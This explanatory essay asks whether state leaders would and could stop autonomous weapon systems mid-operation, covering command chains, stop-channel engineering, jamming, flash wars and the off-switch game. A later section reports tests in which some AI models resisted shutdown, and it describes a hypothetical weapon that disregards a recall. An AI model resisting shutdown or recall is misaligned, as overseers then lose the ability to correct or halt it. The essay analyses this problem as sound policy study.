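# Whether State Leaders Would Stop an Autonomous Military System Already in Action

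## What stopping a machine already at war involves

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had weapons of roughly this kind for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or hunt enemy radars. In the past few years, drones that pick their own targets have killed people in Ukraine. It is an open question whether a national leader would order such a system to stop once it was fighting, and whether the order would work.

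Whether a leader would stop an autonomous military system already in action is an open question, mainly because no leader has yet faced the choice in full, as far as the public record shows. The evidence is indirect. Engineers can work out how a stop order might fail, historians know of leaders who tried to halt ordinary operations, and researchers have run wargames and surveys on related questions.

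Leaders are getting closer to facing this choice, though. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases. Near Bakhmut, about two years ago, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. People had selected the area, and AI identified the targets within it. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. It had no link to any operator during the flight, so nobody could have called it back, including the launch crew and the Kremlin.

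The United States, meanwhile, is building a four-star headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Pentagon officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. (Many of the machines it will gather up still have a human pilot at a remote screen, so the name runs somewhat ahead of the hardware.)

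### In, on and out of the loop

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a directive that dates from 2012. The department distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks of a certain model do not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is selecting its own targets.

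The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, because something in the surroundings triggers the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the core problem with such weapons. It also means that a leader who halts an autonomous weapon may be cancelling an attack that nobody specifically ordered, unlike an artillery bombardment, which somebody planned.

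The usual way to sort these weapons is by where the human stands in the machine's cycle of finding, choosing and attacking.

- **In the loop.** The machine cannot attack until a person approves. The Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, can run the whole cycle by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call. The example comes from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026.
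- **On the loop.** The machine attacks on its own unless a supervising person stops it. Phalanx, the US Navy's gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship, works this way. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, list it with Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as defences over which a human supervisor keeps an override, meaning an order that cancels or changes what the machine is doing.
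- **Out of the loop.** Nobody can approve or stop an attack once the machine is active. Israel's Harpy drone, which has detected and destroyed enemy radars since the early 1990s, is the standard example.

These positions depend on orders as much as on hardware. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but crews have reportedly run it with more human involvement. A force could also run the same drone with less by changing its procedures. Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often speak as if it did.

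Having a human in the loop can also mean very little. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the UN arms talks as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends exercises hardly any judgment. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

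Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, goes further and argues that the whole scheme is misleading. Deveraux reasons that because people design the weapon, give it a task and decide when and where to use it, a human is always in the loop, and the only question is where to draw the loop. This is a fair objection when deciding who may launch a weapon, which is Deveraux's concern, but it is less helpful for stopping one. Once the weapon is in the air, its design and tasking are already settled, and what matters to a leader is whether anybody can still intervene, a narrow point that the loop terms do capture.

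Governments have been slow to agree even on how to define autonomous weapons. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) reports that negotiators reached a preliminary agreement on a definition in September 2026. But a UN conference two months later ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026).

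### Seconds, hours and weeks

A leader might try to intervene in an engagement, a mission or a campaign, and the time available differs enormously between them.

An engagement is one attack on one target. When Phalanx fires at an incoming missile, the engagement lasts seconds, which is too little time for a head of government to stop it. A leader can influence engagements only beforehand, through rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a force may use its weapons.

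A mission is one sortie or patrol, which for a drone typically lasts between tens of minutes and several hours. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The brigade commander might well want to call off the mission at that point rather than let the swarm hunt the tanks one by one. A president would be involved only if more were at stake, for example if the tanks had fled across the border into a country that was not at war.

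A campaign is the whole operation and runs for days or weeks, often longer, so a leader has time to hear reports, consult and change course. Stopping can also be much easier, because a government can halt most of the campaign by launching no new sorties, without recalling any weapons in flight.

An order to stop can also involve different parts of the machine. Firlej and Taeihagh split a weapon into at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. An order to hold fire concerns only the trigger, so the drone may keep flying and tracking targets. An order to return home also involves navigation.

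Few leaders can operate the controls themselves, so an order to stop the system usually has to pass through other people. In the United States, an order runs from the president to the secretary of defense (now also called the secretary of war) and then to a combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of a region or function. It may then pass through a joint task force, a division, a brigade and a battalion before it reaches the person at the console. Other countries have different chains of command, and a leader in a hurry can skip levels.

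Deveraux wants the authority to launch to sit well down the chain of command. Joint task forces or divisions would hold it for the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or even battalions would hold it for the rest. Deveraux argues that keeping it with the secretary or a combatant commander would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" and limit its use. The president is not part of the earlier approvals either. Under the 2023 directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review most new autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. A president could therefore easily learn that a particular weapon exists and is in action only from the report that it has gone wrong, and that report has to pass up the chain of command before the president can respond with an order.

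### Four conditions

For a leader's intervention to succeed, four things must all happen:

1. The leader learns of the problem in time.
2. The leader decides to stop the weapon.
3. The order reaches the weapon.
4. The weapon complies.

The last two depend on the stop channel, which is the communication link and the onboard function that let someone tell a weapon to stop. Jamming can cut the link, and the software can malfunction.

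Official documents tend to omit the leader's decision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the weapons directive, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition covers information about what the system is doing, a working communications link and the machine's obedience. It doesn't cover whether anyone would choose to use the ability, and some hypothetical figures show how much that choice can matter.

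Suppose the leader learns of the problem in time with probability 0.9 and then decides to stop the weapon with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the order then reaches the weapon with probability 0.8, and that the weapon then obeys it with probability 0.95. The probability that all four steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.34. The intervention would therefore fail about two times out of three, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

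| Case (invented figures) | Learns in time | Decides to stop | Order arrives | Weapon complies | All four hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| More willing leader | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Perfectly obedient weapon | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Making the weapon perfectly obedient would raise the overall probability only from 0.34 to 0.36, while increasing the leader's willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.62. The overall probability is a product, so raising one factor from *a* to *b* multiplies it by *b*/*a*, and the lowest factor has the most room for gain.

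Willingness isn't the weak point in every case. In an engagement that lasts seconds, the chance that a leader hears in time might be 0.01, and then even the more willing leader would stop the machine less than once in a hundred tries. For the drone over Zaporizhzhia, the chance of an order arriving was zero, so the chance of a leader stopping it was also zero, whatever the other probabilities were.

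The probability of each step has to be conditional on the steps before it, because the steps are not independent. If a jammer is on half of the time and blocks both reports and orders while on, each gets through half of the time. But when a report has just arrived, the jammer is off, so an order sent straight away will arrive too. The probability that both get through is therefore 0.5, not the 0.25 given by multiplying the two separate probabilities. Delay lowers that probability, because the jammer may come back on while a leader deliberates for an hour.

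The weapon may also stop without the leader's intervention, so the product is not the overall chance that it stops. An operator or a brigade commander may halt it long before the news reaches the capital. The weapon's own limits may also stop it. The Department of Defense requires that a system unable to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended break off or ask an operator before continuing. A figure of 0.34 for the leader is much less alarming if the people lower in the chain of command are reliable.

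### Three ways of acting like a human

How often a leader would need to step in depends on what the machine does when left alone. People often treat three separate abilities as one when they ask whether it would act as a human soldier would.

If a machine fires where a competent soldier would fire and holds back where the soldier would hold back, a leader has no more reason to intervene than with troops. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought this was a long way off. They argued that matching a conscientious soldier at telling fighters from civilians, and at weighing civilian harm, would require solving many deep research problems, and they noted that learned systems can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily catch. AI has improved a great deal since then, and Deveraux sees no technical reason why a machine could not recognise the typical signs of a fighter, such as a carried weapon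 or an enemy uniform. But even if error rates were equal, soldiers mostly err one at a time, whereas a thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. An error that large can affect a whole campaign, and problems of that size do reach a head of government.

A machine at war also has to read its opponent's signals, the plainest of which on the battlefield is surrender. Deveraux cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that robots can make judgments so dependent on context, but grants that in some kinds of warfare the conventions of surrender are clear enough for a machine to recognise. Signals between states are subtler. A warship may turn away, or an air force may suspend operations for a night to see whether the other side will do the same. A machine could choose its targets as well as a good soldier would and still miss these signals. The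 result could be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse through acts that were not meant to escalate it. A leader would then have to notice the signal and act on it in the machine's place, which means stepping in even though the weapon is working as its designers intended.

Soldiers also hesitate, and sometimes they refuse. A pilot may ask for confirmation, or a battery commander may hold back an order that makes no sense to him. This stops some attacks without any leader knowing they needed stopping. The American requirement that a system break off or ask an operator provides a little of the same check, but it applies only when a set limit on time, area or other conditions is breached, while a soldier can hesitate because something seems wrong. With fewer people able to refuse, more of the responsibility for stopping attacks falls to those who remain, and ultimately to the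 head of government. But soldiers can also resist a ceasefire. Troops who have just lost friends may keep shooting after the order to stop, which a machine with a working stop channel would not do.

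## Whether a stop order could arrive and be obeyed

A stop order can arrive too late or not at all, and a machine that receives it might still carry on. Engineers know a good deal about delays and lost signals, but there is less evidence on disobedience, and most of it comes from AI models unrelated to weapons.

### The time a leader needs

Nuclear forces have the fastest arrangements for warning a president and sending back an order. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, estimated that news of a Soviet launch probably reached American command centres in less than a minute. But once officials had met and reviewed the information, only a few minutes would remain for the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* also says leaders would have a few minutes to recognise a false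 alarm and call off a retaliatory attack. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* cites a century of psychological research to argue that people need at least a minute to reach a sound judgement.

A few minutes is therefore about the best a head of government could manage, and only with satellites watching and staff on permanent alert for this one event. Ordinary drones and missiles get much less attention. When India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan, the missile flew over the country for several minutes and crashed before India said anything, according to the foreign-policy outlet Inkstick.

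A few minutes is far too long for a close-in gun such as Phalanx. The Navy could lose the ship if the gun had to wait even for a crew member to approve each shot, as Leys points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018).

A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, leaves more time for a stop order. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to reach the leader, the decision takes 15 and the order takes another 10, for a total of 45 minutes. If the munition can stay up for two hours, the order arrives before the end of the flight only if the need to stop it arises in the first 75 minutes. If that need is equally likely to arise at any moment of the flight, the chance that the order arrives in time is about 63%.

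| System | Time available | Chance that a 45-minute order arrives before the end (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, one engagement | Seconds | 0 |
| Loitering munition | 2 hours | 0.63 |
| Drone operation | 1 week | Over 0.99 |

The middle figure is generous. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the first clear sign that it chose a bad target may be the explosion. A leader might recall the munition because of a ceasefire, but would rarely learn of a mistake in time to do so. In a week-long operation, by contrast, a bad strike on Monday can warn leaders about all the drones due to fly on Tuesday.

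The Arms Control Association's *Army of None* describes Sea Hunter, an experimental US Navy ship that could sail for months without a crew. Leaders would have time to send a stop order to a ship like this, but they might no longer be able to reach it.

### Flash wars and the crash of 2010

Even a long operation could escalate within seconds if the two sides' autonomous systems reacted to each other. Suppose a drone classifies an approaching aircraft as a threat and fires. The other side's systems fire back, perhaps at more than one target, and the first side's systems respond. Each step takes a fraction of a second, so several rounds may be over before the first report reaches a person. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, warned of such a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018) and again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

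Leys adds that a government can't be certain when its own weapons might fire the first shot, because that depends partly on how they interact with the enemy's. Experience doesn't solve this, because both sides keep replacing their systems, and what they learned about how the old ones interacted may not apply to the new ones.

The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), records that the market fell more than 5% within minutes, then recovered. Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45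 in the afternoon. The fund manager and similar investors together sold about 80,000, while other investors of that kind bought about 50,000. It also reports that the exchange's software halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28.

When trading resumed, buyers came back, and the price climbed from about 1,056 to 1,097 within three minutes, according to testimony that month from CME Group, which runs the exchange. The fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51. The pause therefore worked by interrupting everyone else's reaction, without stopping the program that had done so much of the selling. In a later statement, CME Group (2010) said the five-second pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. A pause also lets algorithms reset their parameters, according to the regulators' final report, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces.

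One recovery after one pause is weak evidence, and this pause covered only one contract. Individual shares kept falling, and a few traded at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. Some later evidence comes from March 2020, when 15-minute halts across the whole American market appear to have calmed trading, according to the MWCB Working Group, an industry panel that reviewed them.

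The crash does show that automated systems with different owners can drive one another to a result that none of the owners wanted, but it is a weaker guide to how fast a war would spread. An order to sell crosses a network almost instantly, while a drone takes time to reach its target. Forces already in contact might exchange fire within seconds, but the next round of attacks could take minutes or hours to arrive, and people can use that time to intervene. Cyberattacks are an exception. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) take the danger seriously, but they also note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that military accidents have raised tensions between countries many times and that no known war has begun by accident. However, people were making the decisions in those cases, and some had time to reconsider.

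A military version of the five-second pause would be much harder to arrange. Every E-Mini trade went through the exchange's computers, so one rule stopped everyone at once and left nobody exposed. Two armies share no such system, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a clearly mistaken trade. The nearest substitute is for each side to build a pause into its own machines. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something like this, with automatic safeguards that would restrict what military AI may do once fighting passes a set threshold, giving leaders time to assess the situation. For instance, a navy might let its drones open fire on their own no more than five times in an hour, then require human approval for everything except self-defence.

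A one-sided pause is risky because the enemy can keep shooting. An enemy who learned the threshold could even provoke five shots and then attack during the pause. To get closer to what the exchange did, the two governments would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause and how long it lasts. They would also need a way to tell each other that it had begun, such as a hotline, and a way to check for themselves that the other side's machines had stopped. The hard part would be checking, because a drone that is holding fire looks much like one that is waiting for a better shot.

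### Jamming and lost links

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone's receiver uses, so the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. A jammer that is closer to the drone than the operator is has an advantage, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 2 kilometres away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the stop order. Directional antennas and signals spread over many frequencies reduce this advantage, but not always enough for the order to get through.

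Armies have responded by trying to do without the radio link. Jamming and false GPS signals made drones less effective in Ukraine from the late summer of 2024, according to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, and Ukrainian forces went back to steering some of theirs by wire. The report concludes that such countermeasures make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent. A drone that finds its own targets can complete its mission after losing contact, when a remotely piloted one would be useless.

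A stop order may fail to reach a weapon for reasons other than jamming. Leys lists attacks on satellites, cyberattacks and the cutting of undersea cables as threats to military communications. Even with every link intact, a large fleet can send more messages than its operators and their networks can handle. A weapon might also be built to ignore radio signals because that makes it harder to hack.

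All of these are reasons to build a weapon that works without a communications link, and armed forces most want autonomy where they expect that link to fail. But a weapon whose receiver is off or out of range can't receive a stop order.

Leys works through an invented case. The United States and China go to war in the South China Sea and quickly destroy much of each other's communications. Before that happens, the United States sends out a handful of autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which nobody can tell about it, sinks a Chinese cruiser, and American officials have to admit that they can't call off the rest until they have restored their satellites. China breaks off the talks. In this story the president knows everything and wants to stop, and it makes no difference. (Some theorists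 would cut the link on purpose, to make a threat believable.)

A limit that the weapon can enforce by itself still works in such a case. The simplest is a timer. If the submersibles had carried one that disarmed them after ten days, the cruiser would have been safe, but each submersible could have patrolled for only ten days before needing a replacement. A geographic limit keeps a weapon inside a set area, but it requires the weapon to calculate its position correctly, and false GPS signals can shift the result. Inertial guidance and terrain-following radar, which cruise missiles already use, avoid that weakness.

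Target lists restrict what a weapon may attack. The American CAPTOR, a torpedo that waits underwater in a capsule, attacks only after it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship, so it should spare a fishing boat. But an enemy cruiser's signature doesn't change when a ceasefire begins, so the torpedo could still attack it. Self-destruction can back up any of these limits, since a drone that blows itself up or crashes into the sea when its time runs out can't attack anyone later. It also wastes a drone that might have been recovered, which matters far more for a ship than for a cheap munition.

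These limits must be set before launch, so a leader can't use them to respond to later news. A cautious leader may therefore restrict the weapons in advance. The Belfer Center expects senior American officials to do this if China blockades Taiwan, using autonomous systems mainly to gather intelligence or lay advanced mines.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

A military may leave out a stop channel even when it could build one, as with nuclear missiles. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays, but operational missiles do not. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch, and that this was a deliberate choice.

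Most of the published reasons come from the United States. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, the co-founder of a technology company, take them from the journalist Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*. The Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for the missiles, refused to add the explosives because the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate the whole force in flight. One of its commanders, General Thomas Power, worried that people with inside knowledge could turn the weapons into duds.

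Frankel thought engineers could address this fear. The destruct code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about four billion combinations. The missile would accept only a few attempts during a short period, and even an enemy who got 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million. Theft was a more serious danger than guessing. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several command centres and adding a "disable code", which a government could send once it had irrevocably decided to fight. After that, the missile would ignore any destruct order, whether it was genuine or sent with a stolen code.

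Frankel calculated that a satellite could send the signal with about 12 watts. Time is a tighter constraint than power. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and a submarine's missile takes about half that. Within that time somebody has to detect the launch, tell the command centre, decide, transmit the code and inform the country under the missile's path. That country would also want proof that the missile had been disabled. Frankel considered disarming the warhead by radio, the cheapest method, but rejected relying on it alone because the other side couldn't see that it had worked and might retaliate anyway. One alternative was to set off a very small nuclear explosion in space, which X-ray detectors could confirm.

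The United States has no way to stop a nuclear missile after launch, although it signed a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union that obliges each side to make every effort to render harmless a nuclear weapon launched by accident. Fear of sabotage and the tight timetable only partly explain this. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was *no* risk, and no engineer can promise that. Retired submarine commanders disliked adding such a system because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. A president who can call a missile back may also be more willing to launch it, either on an early warning that could be false or as a game of chicken, though Frankel thought the latter unlikely.

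Allen and Levin argue that secure radio links have improved so much that the old objection to a stop channel no longer holds. They may well be right about the radio, but a harder objection is that an enemy who stole the codes could disarm much of a country's deterrent at once, just when it was needed. If each drone has its own code, an enemy who steals one code can compromise only one drone, so the case against a stop channel is much weaker for drones.

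### When a stop channel is worth having

A designer can weigh the dangers of lost and forged stop orders in the same calculation. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the mission is sound, in which case letting the weapon continue is worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that something has gone wrong, in which case it is worth −20. Stopping is worth 0. Without a stop channel, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

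With the channel added, the commander sends a stop order when the mission has gone wrong, and the enemy blocks it with probability *j*. An order that gets through saves 20, so the channel saves an average of 0.3 × 20 × (1 − *j*), or 6(1 − *j*). When the mission is sound, the enemy forges a stop order with probability *f*, and the weapon's owner loses 10 if that happens, so the average loss from the channel is 0.7 × 10 × *f*, or 7*f*. The channel benefits the owner on average only if 6(1 − *j*) > 7*f*.

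| Invented figures | Mild interference (*j* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1) | Severe interference (*j* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, 6(1 − *j*) | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Success lost, 7*f* | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Value with a stop channel | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Value without one | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under mild interference the channel is plainly worth having. Under severe interference it does slightly more harm than good.

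Jamming alone never produces that second result. If the enemy can't forge orders, *f* is 0, and even a channel that works one time in a hundred is better than none, leaving aside what it costs to build. Under severe interference, the designer would only have to bring *f* below about 0.17 for the channel to be worth having again. On Frankel's figures, good codes should keep *f* far below that if the enemy has to guess them, but they don't help against a stolen key or a hacked computer. Spending money on protecting the codes may therefore improve a stop channel more than spending it on a stronger signal.

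The sum also assumes that the commander always notices the problem and orders a stop. With the earlier starting probabilities for a leader (0.9 for learning in time and 0.5 for deciding to stop), the harm avoided falls to 45% of the figures in the table. Under mild interference, the harm avoided is then 2.16, still well above the cost of 0.7.

Another choice is what the weapon should do when it loses contact. If it stops, a jammer can defeat it without forging a stop order. With these numbers it should carry on, since continuing without contact is worth +1 on average. But if the chance that something has gone wrong rises from 0.3 to just over one third, stopping becomes better. That chance usually grows with time, as targets move and governments negotiate, so a sensible rule might let a weapon continue for an hour without contact but not for two weeks.

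### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines almost the same problem from the machine's side. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

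The robot's incentive to wait, called Δ, is the expected value of letting the human decide minus the value of the better of the other two options. With the payoffs above and a human who always decides correctly, waiting is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 1, so Δ is 6. If the enemy can block and forge the human's orders, waiting is worth 7(1 − *f*) − 6*j*. Subtracting the 1 for acting at once gives Δ = 6(1 − *j*) − 7*f*, which is positive exactly when the designer gains from including a stop channel.

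Under severe interference, a sound mission receives a forged stop order 20% of the time, and a mission that has gone wrong receives a real one 20% of the time, so a stop order gives the machine no evidence about whether the mission has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case and compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to. Under mild interference, a stop order raises the probability that the mission has gone wrong from 0.3 to about 0.77, and a machine that shared its owner's goals would have reason to obey.

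They prove that a robot never has a reason to disable its switch if the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is certain of what the human wants, however, has reason to keep the switch *only* if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with a human of limited rationality, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, though, that a robot that is too unsure will keep asking and be of little use.

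For weapons, the worrying combination is highly confident targeting software and orders that might be fake. But the game assumes a machine that evaluates its orders and can disable the switch, and designers don't have to build one. They can make the stop function a separate circuit that cuts the trigger whatever the targeting software has calculated. People then make the calculation about *j* and *f* once, before the weapon leaves the factory.

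### Machines that resist and machines that obey

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests in 2025 and 2026 in which some AI models resisted shutdown during a task, though clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. These results are weak evidence about weapons, which may run much narrower software and can have a stop function outside it. They are still a good reason to test any weapon controlled by a general-purpose model.

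Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list resistance to shutdown among the known risks of such weapons. They imagine a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall because it conflicts with the mission. Such a failure is possible, but they cite no case of a weapon behaving this way. On present evidence, a jammed link is a far more likely reason for a stop order to fail.

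A drawback of perfect obedience is that a machine that never resists a stop order won't resist an order to attack either. The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) use this to argue against autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey*. They grant for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better. But that law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters without ever requiring it, so a soldier with a lawful target can still decide not to shoot. Their best-known example is George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed and holding up his trousers, whereas a machine would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies of such machines would use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

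Others have based a similar argument on compassion, though one could reply that soldiers also feel anger and sometimes act on it. Shany and Shereshevsky base theirs on the choice itself. They think human dignity requires that neither the attacker nor the person under attack face an outcome already fixed, so they want an operator, in or on the loop, to be able to intervene during the attack. They admit that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh this argument. They also accept that engineers might one day build machines that sometimes hold back as people do, but see few signs that any state plans to.

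"Fixed" is perhaps too strong a word for a weapon whose own commander doesn't know what it will hit. Still, a head of government will usually hear of an attack too late to spare one man in a trench, so any mercy would have to be in the orders given beforehand. An army could write some mercy into its rules of engagement, and drones would apply it more consistently than tired soldiers do. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing one to spare a soldier because he is holding up his trousers.

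## Why a leader might stop the machine or let it run

A working stop channel is useful only if the leader wants to use it. There is no direct precedent, so scholars have to reason from what leaders usually want and how governments bargain in a crisis. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, admits that such arguments are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence on nuclear threats, bluffs and the ending of wars. Scholars can use theory to identify the pressures on a leader, but not to measure how strong those pressures would be.

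### Reasons to stop

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume leaders would give up choices. Horowitz thinks this conflicts with leaders' usual desire to keep their choices open so that they can decide how far a conflict escalates. Armed forces also like control. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who ran the command responsible for American bombers, wanted the B-21, then in development, to carry a crew, especially on nuclear missions. Leaders and generals who feel this way about bombers may care less about controlling a cheap drone, but a president who feared a wider war would probably want the same control over both.

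Leaders also take the blame for disasters, even when a machine causes them. Leys cites a study that found people hold civilian and military leaders just as responsible when an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills. The blame probably grows once the leader knows about the problem. A president can call it an accident when a drone hits a hospital, but if another drone from the same fleet hits a second hospital the next day, people will ask why the fleet was still flying.

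The possibility of a malfunction can also make it easier to back down. In a hypothetical scenario from Leys, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians. Russia blames the battery's autonomous targeting system, and nobody can check whether that is true. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States would rather not fight Russia, and because the shooting may have been an accident, it can propose inspections instead. A leader whose own drones had attacked the wrong target could use the same excuse and present the halt as restraint. The victims might not be satisfied, though, and Leys adds that a government may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect its credibility.

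Losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing a person. Leys contrasts the outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. A president who has lost only drones can stop fighting without facing grieving families.

### Reasons to let it run

For the same reason, a leader may feel less need to stop. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) uses a standard inequality in which a government is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is the cost of the war. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *v* is 10 and *c* is 8. Fighting is worth −2, so the government should stay out. If drones reduce the cost to 4, fighting is worth +2. This applies mainly when a strong country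 fights a weak one, because an enemy that can bomb a country's cities keeps the cost high whatever that country sends to the front.

Stopping the machine can make a leader look weak, particularly after a public threat. Political scientists call the domestic political damage leaders suffer for backing down "audience costs". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments program red lines into their drone fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. The fleets begin to trade increasingly large attacks. By then the leaders want to reverse the process, but doing so would look weak to their constituents. The scenario ends with the death of almost everyone, but the incentive to avoid looking weak is ordinary in politics.

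A leader may also fear losing forces while they stand down. Horowitz describes the worry that a country fighting at machine speed could lose before its leaders had time for a reasoned decision. Even an hour's pause looks dangerous to a leader who shares that worry. Misreading the enemy makes the fear worse. Johnson notes that leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. If some enemy drones keep firing after a ceasefire because they have lost their link, a leader may well take it for treachery and send his own drones back into action.

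A leader might also let the machine run in the hope that it is right. A president who hears that a swarm has attacked an unexpected target can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or a good decision based on sensor data that nobody in the capital has seen. Johnson argues that people defer to machines in such cases because they assume that the output rests on hard science, know that the software works at speeds and levels of complexity beyond them, and fear being outsmarted. Sometimes deferring is the correct choice. Horowitz argues that people trust a new technology too much in its early "hype" period and can later trust it too little, once it has become better than its reputation. A leader would therefore let the machine run too often in the hype period and could stop it too often later.

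Leaders also overestimate their ability to control events, according to Johnson. This can lead even leaders with doubts to delay a halt, because they have less reason to stop the drones now if they are sure they can do it later.

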